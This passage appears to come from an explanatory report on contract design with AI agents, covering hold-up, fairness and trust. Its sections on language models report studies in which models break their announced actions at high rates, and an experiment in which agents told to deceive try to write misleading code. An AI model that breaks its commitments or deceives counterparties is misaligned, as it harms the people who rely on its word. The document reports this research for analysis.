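Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference with a model in which people dislike both unequal profits and breaking their word. Suppose that in the adaptation example, breaking a promise feels to the buyer like losing 5. A selfish buyer will then keep a promise to pay up to 5, which is too little to cover the seller's cost. A fairer buyer also dislikes earning more than the seller. Each 1 it withholds puts it 2 further ahead, so if it dislikes every 1 of that lead as much as losing 0.25, withholding 1 is worth only 0.5 to it. It will therefore keep a promise to pay up to 10, and the seller can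 invest.

Fairness has the opposite effect on threats. A seller that dislikes ending up with less than the buyer values each extra 1 in an offer at more than 1, because it also narrows the gap between them by 2. Refusing would also leave them unequal, with the seller losing 8 and the buyer getting nothing. If the seller dislikes each 1 of the gap as much as losing 1, a dislike of backing down worth 5 raises the lowest offer it will accept by only 1.7.

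The threshold of 0.8 from the adaptation example is a special case of a threshold in the model. If an investment of *F* creates a value of *G*, nobody should invest without messages once the share of selfish buyers exceeds (*G* − *F*)/(*G* + *F*). That is 20% for the adapted unit and 25% in the Stockholm experiment. Earlier experiments had put the selfish share at about 30%, so the model predicts no investment in Stockholm. A third of the students invested anyway and on average lost money, so many of them were probably too optimistic about their partners.

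People might keep promises because they dislike breaking their word, or because they dislike disappointing someone who is counting on them. If the second explanation is right, a buyer that knows the seller expects 15 might honour even a renegotiable option. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two explanations experimentally and found that expectations could not account for the effect of promises. This supports asking the buyer for an explicit promise rather than relying on it to respect the seller's expectation.

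### What language models do

People often choose to rely on fairness when they write contracts. In the experiments in *Fairness and Contract Design*, employers could offer an enforceable incentive, a generous wage paid in advance, or a bonus that they were free to withhold. Most chose the bonus, and it worked better than the enforceable incentive when some players were fair-minded. The advance wage worked worse than either.

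Kirshner, Pan and Wu gave language models a similar choice in *The AI Agent's Dilemma* (2025). According to Yao and colleagues, the models mostly chose enforceable incentives, while people often chose the voluntary bonus. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) adds that the models behaved more as theory predicts when they deliberated more. Yao and colleagues also cite an experiment on dividing money in which prompts that strengthened agents' reasoning brought their behaviour closer to theory than to human behaviour. If a firm upgrades to a model that reasons more, the new model may therefore rely less on trust.

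Models also often break promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, nine models departed from an announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. If buyers kept only 43% of their promises, a promise of 15 would bring the seller 6.5 on average, less than the cost of adapting. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models may not have treated them as their own. Most of the models usually showed no awareness in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. A principal that wants its agent to keep a promise might therefore repeat it in the prompt when payment is due.

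In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five copies of one model played ten rounds of each of six games. In each round, every copy planned privately, made its own announcement of what it would do, and then acted.

| Model | Fewest broken announcements | Most broken announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (group reward depends on the least effort) | 61.9% (one player must pay or all lose) |
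| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (group reward depends on the least effort) | 96.7% (diners split the bill equally) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (overfishing destroys a shared lake) | 98.6% (a bar is fun only if it is less than half full) |

These ranges make it hard to treat a model's disposition as the same in every deal. The payment in a hold-up game most resembles the shared restaurant bill, because each diner gains by ordering the expensive meal whatever the others do. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of that game and only 6% in the second, once it had seen the results. The lower rate doesn't apply to a seller with a single deal, because there is no second round.

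A count of broken promises can also mislead. In the restaurant game, Llama's agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one, which left everyone better off. A builder needs to know how often an agent breaks promises in ways that harm the builder.

When Shi and colleagues mixed two models in a group, some agents treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk. This led to payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. A firm therefore has to test its agent with the partner's model, since results from pairing two copies of its own model may not carry over.

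Models also differ in how they treat formal contracts. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus collected 158,388 decisions from five leading systems on whether to break a contract when paying damages would be cheaper than performing it. On identical cases, the share of answers recommending breach differed by 96 percentage points between systems. Rizner relates this to an old legal dispute over whether a contract is a moral promise or a choice between performing and paying. The study measured legal advice rather than the agents' own conduct, but a buyer's agent that treats a contract as a choice may need a larger penalty than one that treats it as a promise.

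### Agents that care about joint profit

In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should build agents to care about others as well as themselves. Their example is a software project shared by two firms. A contract can stop an agent from contributing nothing, but if nobody can verify effort, selfish agents will still do less than would be best for both. In simulations of shared resources, agents instructed to care about others did better than selfish ones under every type of contract tested.

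They also prove that no contract can close the gap between selfish agents, but the proof covers only settings where no available contract makes the best outcome each agent's own best choice. In the adaptation example, the option without renegotiation does make the best outcome each agent's own best choice, so the proof is more relevant when the parties can't rule out renegotiation.

In their model, an agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff. A buyer of this kind still offers nothing for an adapted unit, because the price only moves money from buyer to seller and leaves the total profit at 14. A seller of this kind gets −8 + 14λ from adapting the unit and 10λ from not adapting it, so it adapts if λ is at least 2. The pair then gets the full joint gain, but the seller's principal loses 8.

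A fixed price suits this seller, which adapts the unit whether or not its payment depends on doing so. An advance payment of 11 would therefore leave the seller with 3 and the buyer with 11. The buyer has to pay in advance because a selfish buyer would otherwise take the work without paying. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit agents that care about others, and call for ways to certify an agent's disposition.

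*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) argues against simply training agents to be generous, because an agent that negotiates contracts shouldn't split the difference when its principal could get a better deal. Promise-keeping avoids much of this conflict with the principal's interests, since the principal can decide which promises its agent makes. It also requires less of the population of buyers, with a threshold of 0.53 compared with 0.8 for fairness.

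### Who chooses the disposition

A principal can choose much of its AI agent's character, whereas human negotiators bring their own to a deal. Hadfield and Koh describe this as a two-stage game in which principals choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. A principal often gains from choosing an agent less eager than itself to reach a deal.

The buyer's principal wants an agent that the seller trusts before the investment and that bargains hard afterwards. Suppose the buyer's agent promises to pay 11 for an adapted unit. The table shows the buyer's profit, assuming the buyer gets a plain unit free if the seller doesn't adapt.

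| Buyer's agent | Seller trusts the promise | Seller does not |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the promise | 11 | 10 |
| Breaks the promise | 22 | 10 |

An agent that breaks its promise does at least as well in either case as one that keeps it, so a buyer that can hide its choice of agent will pick the one that breaks it. A seller that works this out won't trust the buyer's agent, so the buyer earns 10 and the seller earns nothing. If the buyer could prove that its agent keeps promises, the buyer would earn 11 and the seller 3. Their combined gain is 4, so together they could spend up to that much on the proof.

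The seller's principal has a similar temptation. It wants the buyer to believe that its agent will refuse a low offer, but if the buyer offers 1 anyway, the principal would rather accept than lose the sale. Agents that really are inflexible can also fail to reach a deal. If the seller's agent refuses less than 15 and the buyer's agent never pays more than 11, an adapted unit worth 22 goes unsold. Hadfield and Koh warn that competition to choose tougher agents could destroy value in this way.

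### Testing a partner's agent

Anyone can claim that an agent is fair, so the builder needs evidence. One possible test is the trust game, in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) adapts this game to estimate how much a model repays trust by default, using a long chain of responses instead of a single answer.

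A test that more closely resembles the deal is more informative. The builder can have the partner's agent promise to pay, then tell it that the work is finished and see whether it does. A few trials may be enough. An agent that keeps its promises 53% of the time, just enough for the seller to break even at 15, would pass all of five independent tests only about 4% of the time.

Making the test resemble the real transaction is harder. Ellingsen and Johannesson could not tell whether people's dislike of lying is a fixed amount or grows with the money at stake. If an agent behaves as though its dislike of lying were fixed, it may pay 1 in a trial and withhold 15 in the real transaction. The partner can also present a cooperative agent for testing and deploy a different one, or change the agent's instructions after the builder has invested.

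Publishing the agent's instructions would help, but Hadfield and Koh note that developers generally keep them hidden. A buyer could instead publish only the relevant instruction, such as "pay 11 if the seller has adapted the unit", and have a neutral host run the agent with it. The agent would also need control of the money, since otherwise its principal could cancel the payment. The agent may not always follow the instruction, but at a price of 11, the seller breaks even if the agent pays 73% of the time.

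### Agents that can read each other's code

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a program equilibrium in 2004, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

In the adaptation example, the buyer could submit a program that pays 11 for an adapted unit and nothing for a plain one. The seller's program would adapt the unit if it found that rule in the buyer's code and leave it plain otherwise. Neither side would gain by changing only its own program. If the buyer removed the rule, it would get a plain unit and earn 10 instead of 11.

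Readable code doesn't guarantee this outcome. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that programs that ignore each other can reproduce any pure equilibrium of the original game. So a buyer's program that always offers nothing and a seller's program that never adapts are also in equilibrium.

Reading code reliably is difficult too. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing an opponent's program was so fragile that the top finishers didn't do it. Language models have made this easier. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing names from the code.

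Whether 88% accuracy is enough depends on how many buyers are honest. Suppose the seller is equally accurate with honest and dishonest programs. If half of all buyers' programs would really pay 11, then 88% of those that appear honest really are, and the seller can safely adapt. If only one in five would pay, the figure falls to 65%, below the 73% the seller needs. Newer models are probably more accurate, but a dishonest buyer can also write code to mislead them. In a later experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, agents told to deceive tried this and did not do much better than their opponents.

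A language model's decisions are much harder to read than a short program, because they depend on billions of numerical weights. The payment rule should therefore be in ordinary code where possible. The seller can then see what the buyer has committed to do, but the code doesn't verify the work. It needs information about whether the seller adapted the unit, and if the buyer's agent supplies that information, the agent can falsely report that the seller did not.

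Where only the buyer's agent can judge the work, the seller could run a copy of that agent before investing. It would describe an adapted unit to the copy, then a plain one, and compare what the copy pays for each. Yao and colleagues probed their buyers similarly. This is risky for the buyer, because the seller could also use the copy to find the highest price the agent would accept. A neutral host can reduce that risk by asking the copy an agreed set of questions and reporting only whether the difference in payment covers the seller's cost.
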